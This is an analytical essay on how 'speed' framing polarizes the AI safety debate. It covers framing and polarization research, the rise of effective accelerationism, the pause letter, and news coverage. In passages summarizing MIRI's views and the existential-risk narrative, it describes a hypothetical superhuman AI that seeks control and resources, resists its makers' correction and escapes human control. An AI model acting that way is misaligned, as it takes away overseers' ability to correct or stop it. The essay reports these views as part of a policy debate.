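# How factional framing around AI speed polarizes the safety debate

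## The dispute over AI speed, and what framing and polarization mean

The dispute over AI speed is about how fast companies should develop the most capable AI systems, and who gets to decide. Some people want development to go as fast as possible, with few or no rules. Others want companies to slow down, or stop for a while, until researchers know how to control what they are building. Many people want neither, or want speed for one technology and caution for another, and their views don't easily fit into an argument about a single speed.

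A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to the rival camps, the term used to mean practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, but it now also covers the fear that machines could outwit their makers. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's future.

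In September 2026 an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the warning drew 142 million views on X alone. It also described a worst case in which both American parties rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, made a similar call. President Trump answered that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, while Barack Obama and Kamala Harris wanted public oversight. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that the fight over speed was by then turning into one over who writes the rules and who can order the industry to stop.

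People who want speed fear losing the benefits of AI or the race to build it. In an October 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. People who want a slowdown fear losing control of the technology. In a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Kaste (2025) described the view of Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Opposing sides can also see the same proposal as a loss. Trump sees a slowdown as help for China, while Chinese critics see it as a "Cold War tactic", judging by the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

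Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, argues that the debate was never about pace, only about who holds authority over the technology. That seems too strong, because someone who expects a superhuman system to kill everyone cares about pace itself, and cares who decides mainly because somebody must be able to halt development.

### What a frame is

Social scientists study arguments like this one using the concept of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is and what people should do. The sociologist Erving Goffman made the idea famous in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He described frames as "schemata of interpretation", patterns that people mostly don't choose and that let them locate, perceive, identify and label what is going on. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) takes that phrase as its starting point.

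Robert Entman, a communication scholar, was more interested in messages. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. The selection favors a particular definition of the problem, and it may also favor a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman allows that communicators may use frames without noticing, so finding a frame in an article isn't evidence that anyone planned it. His definition is the most useful one here, although de Vreese and Lecheler report in *Framing Theory* that scholars have never agreed on one.

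In a small example from the September news, Axios described the Anthropic employee who resigned as low-level and four months into the job, while TechRadar described the same person as one of the company's leading researchers. If a reader saw only one of these descriptions, it would affect how seriously they took the warning before they knew what it said.

Entman's main illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With that wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second experiment described the same options in terms of deaths (400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die),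 and only 22 percent chose the certain one.

The result is an imperfect guide to the AI dispute, because its two wordings describe identical outcomes, while the AI camps emphasize different facts. Another of Entman's examples is closer to the AI case. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. But a frame does not guarantee an effect on readers, since someone with firm views on civil liberties might reject testing under either wording.

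The speed framing presents AI policy as a single choice between going faster and going slower. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found this framing among people in the field. They analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The main moral debate they found was whether to slow down or speed up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, "but not a mix of the two". The interviewees were recruited through LinkedIn events and one researcher coded all the transcripts, so the interview findings are an interpretation of how some engaged professionals talk and do not measure public opinion.

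People also debate AI in terms other than speed. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguishes the camps by how they describe the danger, with some speaking of safety and others of ethics, security or economics. Someone worried about biased hiring software, for example, may have no opinion on how fast frontier models should be developed.

### The same three tasks in both camps

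In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford divided the framing a movement needs into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and somebody to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to achieve it. Motivational framing is the call to action, which has to move people "from the balcony to the barricades", as Benford and Snow put it.

The "accelerate" camp's diagnosis is that delay makes cures arrive late or lets China get there first, and it blames regulators and those who frighten the public. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that call the warnings a paid influence campaign that would entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston is a critic of these accounts, but their charge fits the diagnosis because it names a culprit and a motive. The camp's remedy is to leave the technology unregulated and unmonitored. Its call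 to action draws on the race with China and on Andreessen's moral claim, since if delay kills people, building AI is a duty and objecting to it is worse than a mistake.

The "slow down" camp starts from the difficulty of alignment, or getting an AI system to act in line with human interests. In Kaste's account, the machine learning methods behind ChatGPT made alignment harder, and a superhuman system might act quickly to wipe people out. The camp blames companies that keep building anyway. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) covered one proposed remedy, a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Companies have long since passed that threshold. The camp calls for action on the grounds that time is short, and this had some effect in September 2026, when Axios reported that the employee's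 warning led many members of Congress to call for new rules.

Both diagnoses concern the speed of AI, so each camp proposes what the other sees as the problem. Benford and Snow report that some research suggests a movement's diagnosis limits the remedies its members find reasonable. People who think AI is moving too slowly hear a proposal to slow one part of it as surrender, while those who think it is moving too fast suspect a trick in a proposal to speed up one part.

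The limit is loose, though. Benford and Snow describe an American movement against the death penalty in which one wing wanted abolition and the other worked to save individual clients, and the two kept cooperating. "Slow down" covers at least as wide a range of positions. The open letter called for a six-month pause, and in the same week the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that the danger might require destroying a rogue data center by airstrike. Both positions favor slowing AI but have little else in common.

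Alarm can also discourage activists. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, activists who dwelt on how severe and urgent the threat was came to doubt that they could do anything about it, and they recovered by talking about duty instead. Opponents respond with their own frames, and sociologists call them a countermovement when they organize to do so.

### What "polarized" can mean

People who say that AI has become a polarized issue may mean several things, and one can be true while another is false. *Mass Polarization* (Lelkes, 2016) makes this point about polarization in the American public and tests each meaning separately. Issue polarization means that groups move further apart on what they want done. Affective polarization means that groups come to dislike and distrust each other more, whatever their policy differences. Party sorting means that people's views match their party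 more closely, which can happen without anyone's views becoming more extreme.

An invented town of 200 voters, 100 in each of two parties, illustrates the difference. A pollster asks how fast AI development should go, from 0 (stop) to 10 (as fast as possible), and every voter answers 2, 5 or 8. Voters also rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter's warmth gap is the rating of their own party minus the rating of the other. The pollster repeats the survey five years later. The table gives the results of the first survey and three alternative results for the second.

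| | Voters at 2 | Voters at 5 | Voters at 8 | Party A average | Party B average | Warmth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 60 | 80 | 60 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| Second survey, if dislike grows | 60 | 80 | 60 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| Second survey, if voters change party | 60 | 80 | 60 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Second survey, if voters change their minds | 90 | 20 | 90 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 20 |

If dislike between the parties grows, affective polarization doubles but opinion about AI stays the same. If voters change party, 20 people who want speed move from party A to party B and 20 who want caution move from B to A. The party averages end up 2.4 points apart, although nobody has changed their opinion about AI. If voters change their minds, 60 people leave the middle and opinion in the town has polarized, yet the party averages differ by only 1.8 points, less than when voters only switched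 parties. A pollster who published only party averages would wrongly conclude that opinion had polarized more when voters switched parties than when they changed their minds. The two candidates for mayor could also polarize, moving from 4 and 6 to 1 and 9, without changing any number in the table.

The warmth question copies the "feeling thermometer" in the American National Election Study. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because they grew colder toward the other party. The gap fell a little between 2012 and 2016. They add that dislike can grow in some settings while disagreement over policy shrinks.

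Other measures of dislike are harder to interpret, because some of what looks like hatred of the other party is probably weariness with politics. By 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party, up from 4 or 5 percent in 1960. But objections fall sharply when respondents are told that the future in-law rarely talks politics.

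People have long disagreed about whether ordinary Americans have also moved apart on the issues. The political scientist Morris Fiorina thinks they have mostly sorted by party. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, he wrote that with sorting, "the middle still exists, but it is not welcome in either party". He told Stanford News (2020) that party leaders and activists are deeply polarized but the broader public is not, and Fiorina (2024) saw nothing in the data to change his mind. *America’s Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to him in The American Interest, rejects that reading.

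On the other side, Iyengar and colleagues cite Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders, who found that the gap between where ordinary Democrats and Republicans place themselves ideologically nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. Sorting alone could produce that, as the invented town shows. Abramowitz and Saunders also found a decline in the number of moderates, which is harder to reconcile with Fiorina's view.

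Any claim about polarization also has to name its groups. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, defines polarization as a property of relations between groups, and estimates the ideological and affective kinds separately for 92 countries. In the AI debate, the groups might be political parties or the camps that insult each other online. Psychologists have found that people favor their own group even when the shared trait is trivial, so the camps can be hostile without disagreeing deeply. But party loyalty starts young and every campaign renews it, while AI camps have had only a few years to become part of anyone's identity. Open contempt between camps on X is also weak evidence about voters.

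### Positions with no place on the scale

A differential position is that some technologies should advance faster than others, for example protective ones before dangerous ones. A conditional position is that development should continue, slow or stop depending on a stated test or event.

In an August 2023 post, Emmett Shear, who later ran OpenAI for a few days, called himself a "doomer", the usual insult for people who warn of AI catastrophe, but also "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI (Dazed, 2023). E/acc is short for effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) starts from accelerationism and argues for a slower pace, on the grounds that slow development is smooth and smooth development turns out to be fast. It is unclear where either man belongs on a scale from slow to fast.

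The speed framing may crowd such positions out, so that they lose attention, accurate reporting, support or policy uptake because a two-sided framing dominates. Entman describes how that can happen. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders debated whether to go to war immediately or to impose sanctions first and probably go to war later. They tacitly agreed not to raise negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and journalists did not treat it as news. Few people came to support an option they seldom heard about, so leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes a milder problem of the same kind, in which online discussion flattens into "doomers vs everyone else" and a request for more guardrails sounds to others like a demand for a government lockdown of research.

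Some evidence suggests the debate is less polarized. News outlets have published guides to the many AI factions since at least 2023, and McQue (2026) says outright in an NPR guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, that the debate is not a clash between two sides. Detailed proposals have also received coverage. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that Amodei followed his September appeal with a second essay that set out five parts for AI legislation. Negotiation with Iraq received no comparable coverage.

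It is hard to show that factional framing causes a conditional position to do badly. The position could also do badly because few people find it convincing, or because nobody can agree on the test that would trigger a stop.

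## How an accelerationist countermovement formed and the camps got their names

People who feared an AI catastrophe had been at work for about seventeen years before a named movement formed against them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay about the accelerationists in The New Atlantis. Effective accelerationism appeared in mid-2022. It supplied much of the dispute's vocabulary, including "e/acc" and "decel", and within two days of naming the movement, its founders were telling people to speed AI up or get out of the way.

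### When opponents organize

Sociologists who study countermovements often start from a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, use its definition of countermovements as "networks of individuals and organizations that share many of the same objects of concern" as the movements they oppose. The two sides make rival demands on the state and compete for attention from the same journalists and public. Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement to arise when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to the opposition.

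Brulle and Aronczyk describe a fitting case from the American West. Congress passed the Wilderness Act in 1964 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and both restricted land use. Between 1979 and 1983, ranchers and miners fought back in the "Sagebrush Rebellion". They found an ally in Ronald Reagan, who made one of their leaders Secretary of the Interior.

It is often hard to say when a countermovement began. The NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress in June 1988 that global warming was under way, and Brulle and Aronczyk write that the attack on climate science began in earnest the next year, with a report from a conservative think tank. *Foundations of climate change denial* puts the start in 1992, after the Rio Earth Summit. The date depends on whether a first publication is enough or there has to be a campaign, and the same question applies to e/acc.

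Threatened interests may also predict countermovements less well than one would think. In *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, Furuta and Bromley (2025) followed more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018 to see which acquired organizations opposed to climate action. Countries with more extensive environmental policies were more likely to acquire one, but countries with higher oil revenues, emissions or industrial activity were not. They think that environmental success creates grievances, and then a shared identity, among groups with little else in common. National statistics are a crude measure of interests, though, since a single oil company can pay for a think tank in any country. Furuta and Bromley also accept that corporate money mattered a great deal in the United States.

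Once a countermovement exists, each side has to plan around the other. *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014) describes this in Malaysia, where openly misogynistic arguments were losing force and opponents of women's rights began to argue about proper Islamic behavior instead. Secular women's groups then changed how they presented their own goals. (In Morocco the two sides sometimes worked together, so hostility isn't guaranteed.) Anthis and colleagues call this kind of exchange a "framing contest." The moves they mention include discrediting opponents through their most extreme cases and avoiding restating opponents' claims.

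The two sides need not be equally strong. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (Laschever and Meyer, 2021) compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups and found that both sides grew during policy fights. The gun rights side had steadier income and kept growing longer.

### A name that came before the pause letter

On May 31, 2022, a Twitter user claimed to have "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the post and a reply that gave the philosophy its name. The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long championed AI safety. It also drew on accelerationism, a set of theories about capitalism associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. Land's online followers had already split into left, right and "unconditional" camps.

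The next day a user called Beff Jezos wrote that e/acc is what you get when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer.

The theory fits this case poorly, because AI safety was not winning in May 2022. Asparouhova calls it a cottage research field that rich founders supported much as a financier might support the arts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes it as an "epistemic community", meaning researchers with common commitments, methods and funders, which is not a mass movement. In a half-joking essay of April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky, the field's best-known writer, wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with dignity.

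One could defend the theory by arguing that AI safety was succeeding inside the technology industry, which was what mattered to the engineers involved. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, and e/acc's founders believed that a single way of thinking had taken over the tech world. The threat of a movement's success may also be enough to provoke a countermovement. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) argues that opposing voters turn out when countermovement organizations present a movement's potential victory as a danger to them. But those voters had seen protests. If merely feeling surrounded counts as evidence of the other side's success, it is hard to think of a countermovement that wouldn't fit the theory.

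Asparouhova explains e/acc, more plausibly, as a reaction to something larger than AI safety. After the 2016 election, politicians and the press turned on the technology industry, and many of its workers came to doubt what they had built. By 2022 that criticism had plainly succeeded. On this reading, AI safety was the nearest example of a timidity that founders had resented for years, which would explain why e/acc attracted people who had nothing to do with AI and why it was vague about its own aims. Tarrow and Meyer (2018), in *Challenges of the Anti-Trump Movement*, found a similar pattern in the resistance to Trump, which had a clear opponent and scattered goals.

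E/acc was tiny at first. Among the posts that Know Your Meme collected, a joke e/acc flag from June 2022 got 211 likes, an e/acc joke from January 2023 got 1,109, and an e/acc meme by the musician Grimes got 4,206 in early March. I don't put much weight on the exact numbers, because Know Your Meme picked the examples and Grimes is famous.

Still, the growth came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the pause letter of March 2023, so a single outside event may have enlarged the movement and its opponents at the same time. Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions barely allow for that possibility.

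### From the pause letter to the OpenAI firing

The safety movement's public successes came in the spring of 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter. The first thousand or so signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The movement had gained attention but little else, since no company paused.

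Accelerationists were struck that the signatories asking for restraint included some of the people building AI. Asparouhova argues that technologists normally champion an invention long before the public notices it.

In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed Jezos and his co-founder bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. One of Silicon Valley's best-known investors was now publicly backing a cause that had belonged to pseudonymous accounts. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, as Mother Jones points out, so a slowdown would threaten his financial interests. But the heads of the leading AI companies, who had at least as much at stake, had signed the extinction statement.

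Effective accelerationism had few political allies at first. An informal Twitter poll of effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, and President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, contrary to the movement's aims. The movement had wealthy supporters, including Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, but friendly politicians and campaign money came later. Meyer and Staggenborg's theory therefore explains e/acc's growth in 2023 better than its origin, and even that growth happened with less political help than the theory would suggest.

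On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its first duty was to humanity. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many commentators described the affair as a fight between safety and speed, but Shear, who ran the company for part of that time, said the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

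According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream around the time of these events. The public had already heard of effective altruism through the rise and fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave money to it. Many newspaper readers thus encountered the two movements as a pair, through a corporate crisis that may not have been about either.

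### The case for going faster

Accelerationists' first argument is that waiting does harm. A founding e/acc post of May 31, 2022 conceded that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life, but added that "attempting to stall progress isn't risk free". When the founders went on the podcast Moment of Zen, the topics included the "unpriced opportunity cost" of doomerism and whether people would botch AI as they had botched nuclear power. The harm from delay is easy to overlook. A patient who dies because a drug came ten years late usually never learns that it could have existed, and so doesn't complain to the regulator as someone harmed by a new drug can.

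*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from a premise that many effective accelerationists share, that a civilization spread across the stars would contain an enormous amount of value. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will reject that trade, because those people would all die long before the delay ended. Someone who thinks that slowing down doesn't reduce the risk at all would also reject it.

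Accelerationists also distrust central control. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord treat companies, states and markets as large organisms competing for resources. They think regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, receive poor information about it, and can do great damage if the people at the top are corrupt. They support this with their version of Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in which a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it.

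Suppose, for example, that half of an economy's capital grows by 10 percent a year and the other half doesn't grow. Average growth in the first year is 5 percent. By the second year the growing capital makes up 52.4 percent of the total, so average growth rises to 5.24 percent, even though neither part is growing faster than before. If a regulator had made all the capital grow at 5 percent, the average would have stayed at 5 percent. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

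The arithmetic would be the same if the growing half sold something that slowly poisoned its customers, so it doesn't show whether the growth is good. Trial and error also works only if someone survives the errors, and the other camp doubts that anyone would.

Jezos and bayeslord go further and say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", because physics favors civilizations that capture more energy. Critics reply that something isn't good just because it tends to happen. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, says accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is inevitable, a movement to promote it is also unnecessary.

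The remaining argument is about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition. Sincere "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and "bootleggers" supported the ban because they would profit from it. Andreessen put AI executives who ask for regulation among the bootleggers, since licensing rules would protect them from startups and open-source software. This would explain why the heads of the leading companies signed a warning about their own products. It doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio or Yudkowsky, who had no such market to protect, and a self-interested warning could still be true.

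### The case for a pause

The pause letter asked for less than the reaction to it suggests. It described companies in an out-of-control race to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control, and said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Companies were to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. The letter also stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It became the best-known text of the "slow" side, although its position was conditional.

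MIRI makes a more drastic case in its 2025 text *The Problem*, which Oldenburg and Papyshev compare with Andreessen's manifesto in *The Stories We Govern By*. MIRI argues that an AI system more capable than humans would pursue its own goals, seek control and resources to reach them, and wipe people out either deliberately or as a side effect. It wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with an "off switch" ready before anyone needs it, because a superhuman system could prevent its makers from correcting it and they might not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter, saying it asked for too little.

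Any version of a pause has practical problems. It has to bind every serious competitor, and companies have strong reasons to defect. Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. It is also not obvious what researchers would learn in six months without more powerful models to study.

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that both camps present the future of AI as already determined and so narrow the choices open to governments. This criticism seems fairer to Andreessen than to people who ask for a pause, who must believe that governments can still choose. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text per camp, which tells us little about disagreements within each camp.

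### How the names spread

Accelerationists picked their own name and popularized several of the names for their opponents. "Doomer" is older than the AI dispute. In the 2000s it referred to people who expected oil shortages to bring down civilization, and from 2018 it was also an internet meme about a despairing young man. In their July 2022 text, Jezos and bayeslord used neither "doomer" nor "decel", and wrote instead of "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans in all areas). Bayeslord later tried "apocalyptoids", which didn't catch on.

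By August 2023, "doomer" was familiar enough for Shear to apply it to himself, and by the end of that year the magazine Dazed was explaining it to general readers. "Decel", short for decelerationist, took a little longer to become familiar, and Asparouhova still had to explain it in an essay published after Forbes revealed Jezos's identity.

These words group people by what they oppose. Asparouhova writes that effective accelerationists see the typical decel as an employee of a big technology company who chases promotions and avoids risk. The same word also covers a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Andreessen's manifesto groups its opponents at least as broadly. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that he dismisses people worried about inequality, ethics or safety as "Luddites" or "communists".

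People who use the e/acc label also disagree with each other. Jezos wants intelligence to move beyond biological bodies, but according to the founding text, only "parts of e/acc" agree. Another supporter, quoted by Asparouhova, tells people to build something, whether a family, a startup or better energy policy. In October 2022 a Twitter user reported meeting an effective accelerationist who thought the point was to let the robots win and murder us. Anyone who wanted to discredit the whole movement could use that remark, just as an accelerationist could use Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes against everybody who signed the pause letter.

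The founders said repeatedly that they supported work on alignment, and bayeslord eventually declared that he didn't want to see "a single tweet" claiming otherwise. Grimes had warned them in March 2023 that their tone was frightening people at nonprofits into demanding regulation. She also proposed a variant, "a/acc", for aligned acceleration, which would speed up AI and expand alignment research together. But the founders' slogans did little to suggest that the two could be combined. Jezos said that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death", and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) describes the movement's message as "accelerate or die".

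People could join e/acc just by adding those five characters to their display names, and Asparouhova reports that some well-known founders and investors did. Others joined with reservations. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* supports the movement from a position that is "more moderate in practice". People on the other side had no comparable way to join or leave, because their opponents decided who was a doomer. Shear was unusual in calling himself one.

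Some critics reject the division into two camps. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called effective accelerationists "absolutely bonkers", but she also criticizes the safety camp. *Whose Safety?* cites her argument with Émile Torres that the intellectual roots of AI safety lie in a family of ideologies connected to eugenics. Citation Needed treats both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as thin covers for Silicon Valley's old impulses. But these critics also group together people who disagree about nearly everything.

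A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* welcomes accelerating technology and expects AI to be aligned by default, but has never identified as an effective altruist or an effective accelerationist. The commenter rejects utilitarianism and isn't sure a mind could survive a move from brain to computer, and neither objection has much to do with how fast AI should advance.

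## How news and social media reduce many positions to two

That commenter's view would take a reporter a paragraph to explain, but would probably reach the public in a much shorter form. Somebody summarizes the view and drops its conditions. A reporter or debate organizer sets it against an opponent, social media users pass on the most hostile versions, and readers then assign the next person who speaks to one of the two sides they know. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others, so the sequence as a whole is pieced together rather than directly observed.

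### How a view loses its conditions

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people passed information about a risk along chains of ten. According to the paper's abstract, the messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. People's sense of the danger was passed on more faithfully, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgment. In computer simulations of this process, small biases grew more extreme even when the original message contradicted those biases.

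This kind of retelling probably distorts conditional positions more than plain demands to stop or go faster, because it can drop the condition. Suppose someone says that companies should pause until outside experts can audit their safety rules. A listener who repeats only that companies should pause has left out what would allow them to resume.

People also tend to pass on information that agrees with their first impression of a risk and neglect the rest, according to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*. This can strengthen a group's first impression even when the original information pointed the other way, and it can drive different groups further apart. These findings come from experiments with laypeople, though, and may apply less to journalists and editors, who can check with the source and notice when a qualifier such as "until" has been dropped.

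Anthis and colleagues think that shortening a message can even reverse its effect. Their example is a warning that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is coming, so governments need to regulate the industry strictly. If people repeat only that superintelligence is coming, the message may excite investors and speed up AI development. They point to Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman may have known Yudkowsky's full argument and rejected its conclusion, in which case shortening wasn't the cause.

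### Newspapers, posts and 57 interviews

The same study has the most detailed evidence on how people in the field talk about AI. It uses English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and Twitter posts from January 2018 to April 2023. The researchers kept only the sentences near a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot" in each article, an average of about 84 words per article. They then used a computer to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and to identify groups of related words.

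The researchers gave each group a label. In the newspapers, the words nearest to the "OpenAI" group included "ousted" and "altman". The "X-risk campaigns" group contained both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", although people can campaign against autonomous weapons without expecting the world to end.

These word groups show which words appear in similar contexts. They aren't frames in Entman's sense, because they don't show what problem a writer saw or what remedy the writer wanted. They also can't show whether a writer qualified a claim.

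The interviews fill part of that gap. Anthis conducted 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times, so the 57 interviews covered 44 people. About half lived in the United States, 77 percent were men, and the median participant had worked in AI for five years. Anthis mostly asked about topics from the computer analysis, but participants could raise their own.

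This material contained three debates. The first, about method, was whether to build AI from rules written by experts or let it learn from data. The second, about mind, was whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third was the moral debate about speed.

The debate about mind also loses detail. Other scholars distinguish four roles for an AI system (tool, servant, assistant and mediator), but the people in this study mostly placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. The speed framing may therefore be one example of a general habit of describing AI on one scale at a time.

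On the moral question, people who stressed the risks favored caution and sometimes a slowdown, while those who stressed the benefits favored continuing or accelerating. Some who wanted speed thought ethics was outside their work or already settled. One participant, whom the researchers call Richard, said in 2021 that there was no reason to keep debating it.

Anthis and colleagues don't quantify the tendency to stress benefits or risks but not both, and some of the people they quote are harder to classify. Diana said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." Raymond suggested in 2023 that AI might pull humanity out of a downward spiral, but had warned in 2021 that someone "evil and creative" could do a lot of damage with the tools already available. Raymond's remedy for that risk was more capable AI, a system smart enough to refuse.

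Others on the cautious side worried about racial bias or the power of large companies, or wanted regulators to do more. Someone can hold all of these views without wanting slower development. The division into "slow down" and "speed up" is therefore partly the researchers' own summary of more varied views.

The study also doesn't measure the effects of framing, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge. A two-sided public debate may lead professionals to pick a side, or journalists may be reporting a division that already existed among professionals. The interviews fit either explanation.

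### A stage with room for two teams

In 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, but for different reasons. LeCun expected AI to do much good and saw its dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and was more worried about lost jobs and disinformation.

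*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that the dispute has three sides. "Doomers" fear the end of the world, "boosters" fear that people will miss out on AI's benefits, and "realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI. Any yes-or-no question puts two of these groups on the same side against the third. Boosters and realists both deny that AI threatens human existence, doomers and realists both deny that overregulation is a bigger danger than underregulation, and boosters and doomers both think something like AGI will probably arrive within five years.

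So which people appear to be allies depends on the question asked. A question about speed suits boosters and doomers because each group has an obvious answer. Someone like Mitchell can be placed on either side, depending on whether the questioner is interested in present harms or extinction.

The format can also hide agreement. According to the post, Mitchell acknowledged in an interview that existential risk is possible but a lower priority than other problems. She and Bengio might therefore have had a useful argument about priorities, but the motion was about something else.

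One debate can't show how often reporters pair views this way, and the available figures on news coverage don't either. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) reports a surge of news articles about AI in 2023. Of those about generative AI, which produces text or images, 46 percent were negative, and positive coverage declined. These findings on tone don't show how many factions each article quoted.

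The research behind those figures distinguishes more than two positions. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, describe four narratives:

- The existential risk narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with human extinction as the worst case.
- The effective accelerationist narrative is that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, and that the existential risk is zero or close to it.
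- The immediate risks narrative is that present problems such as deepfake pornography and environmental damage are more pressing than speculation about extinction.
- The balanced risks narrative is that governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

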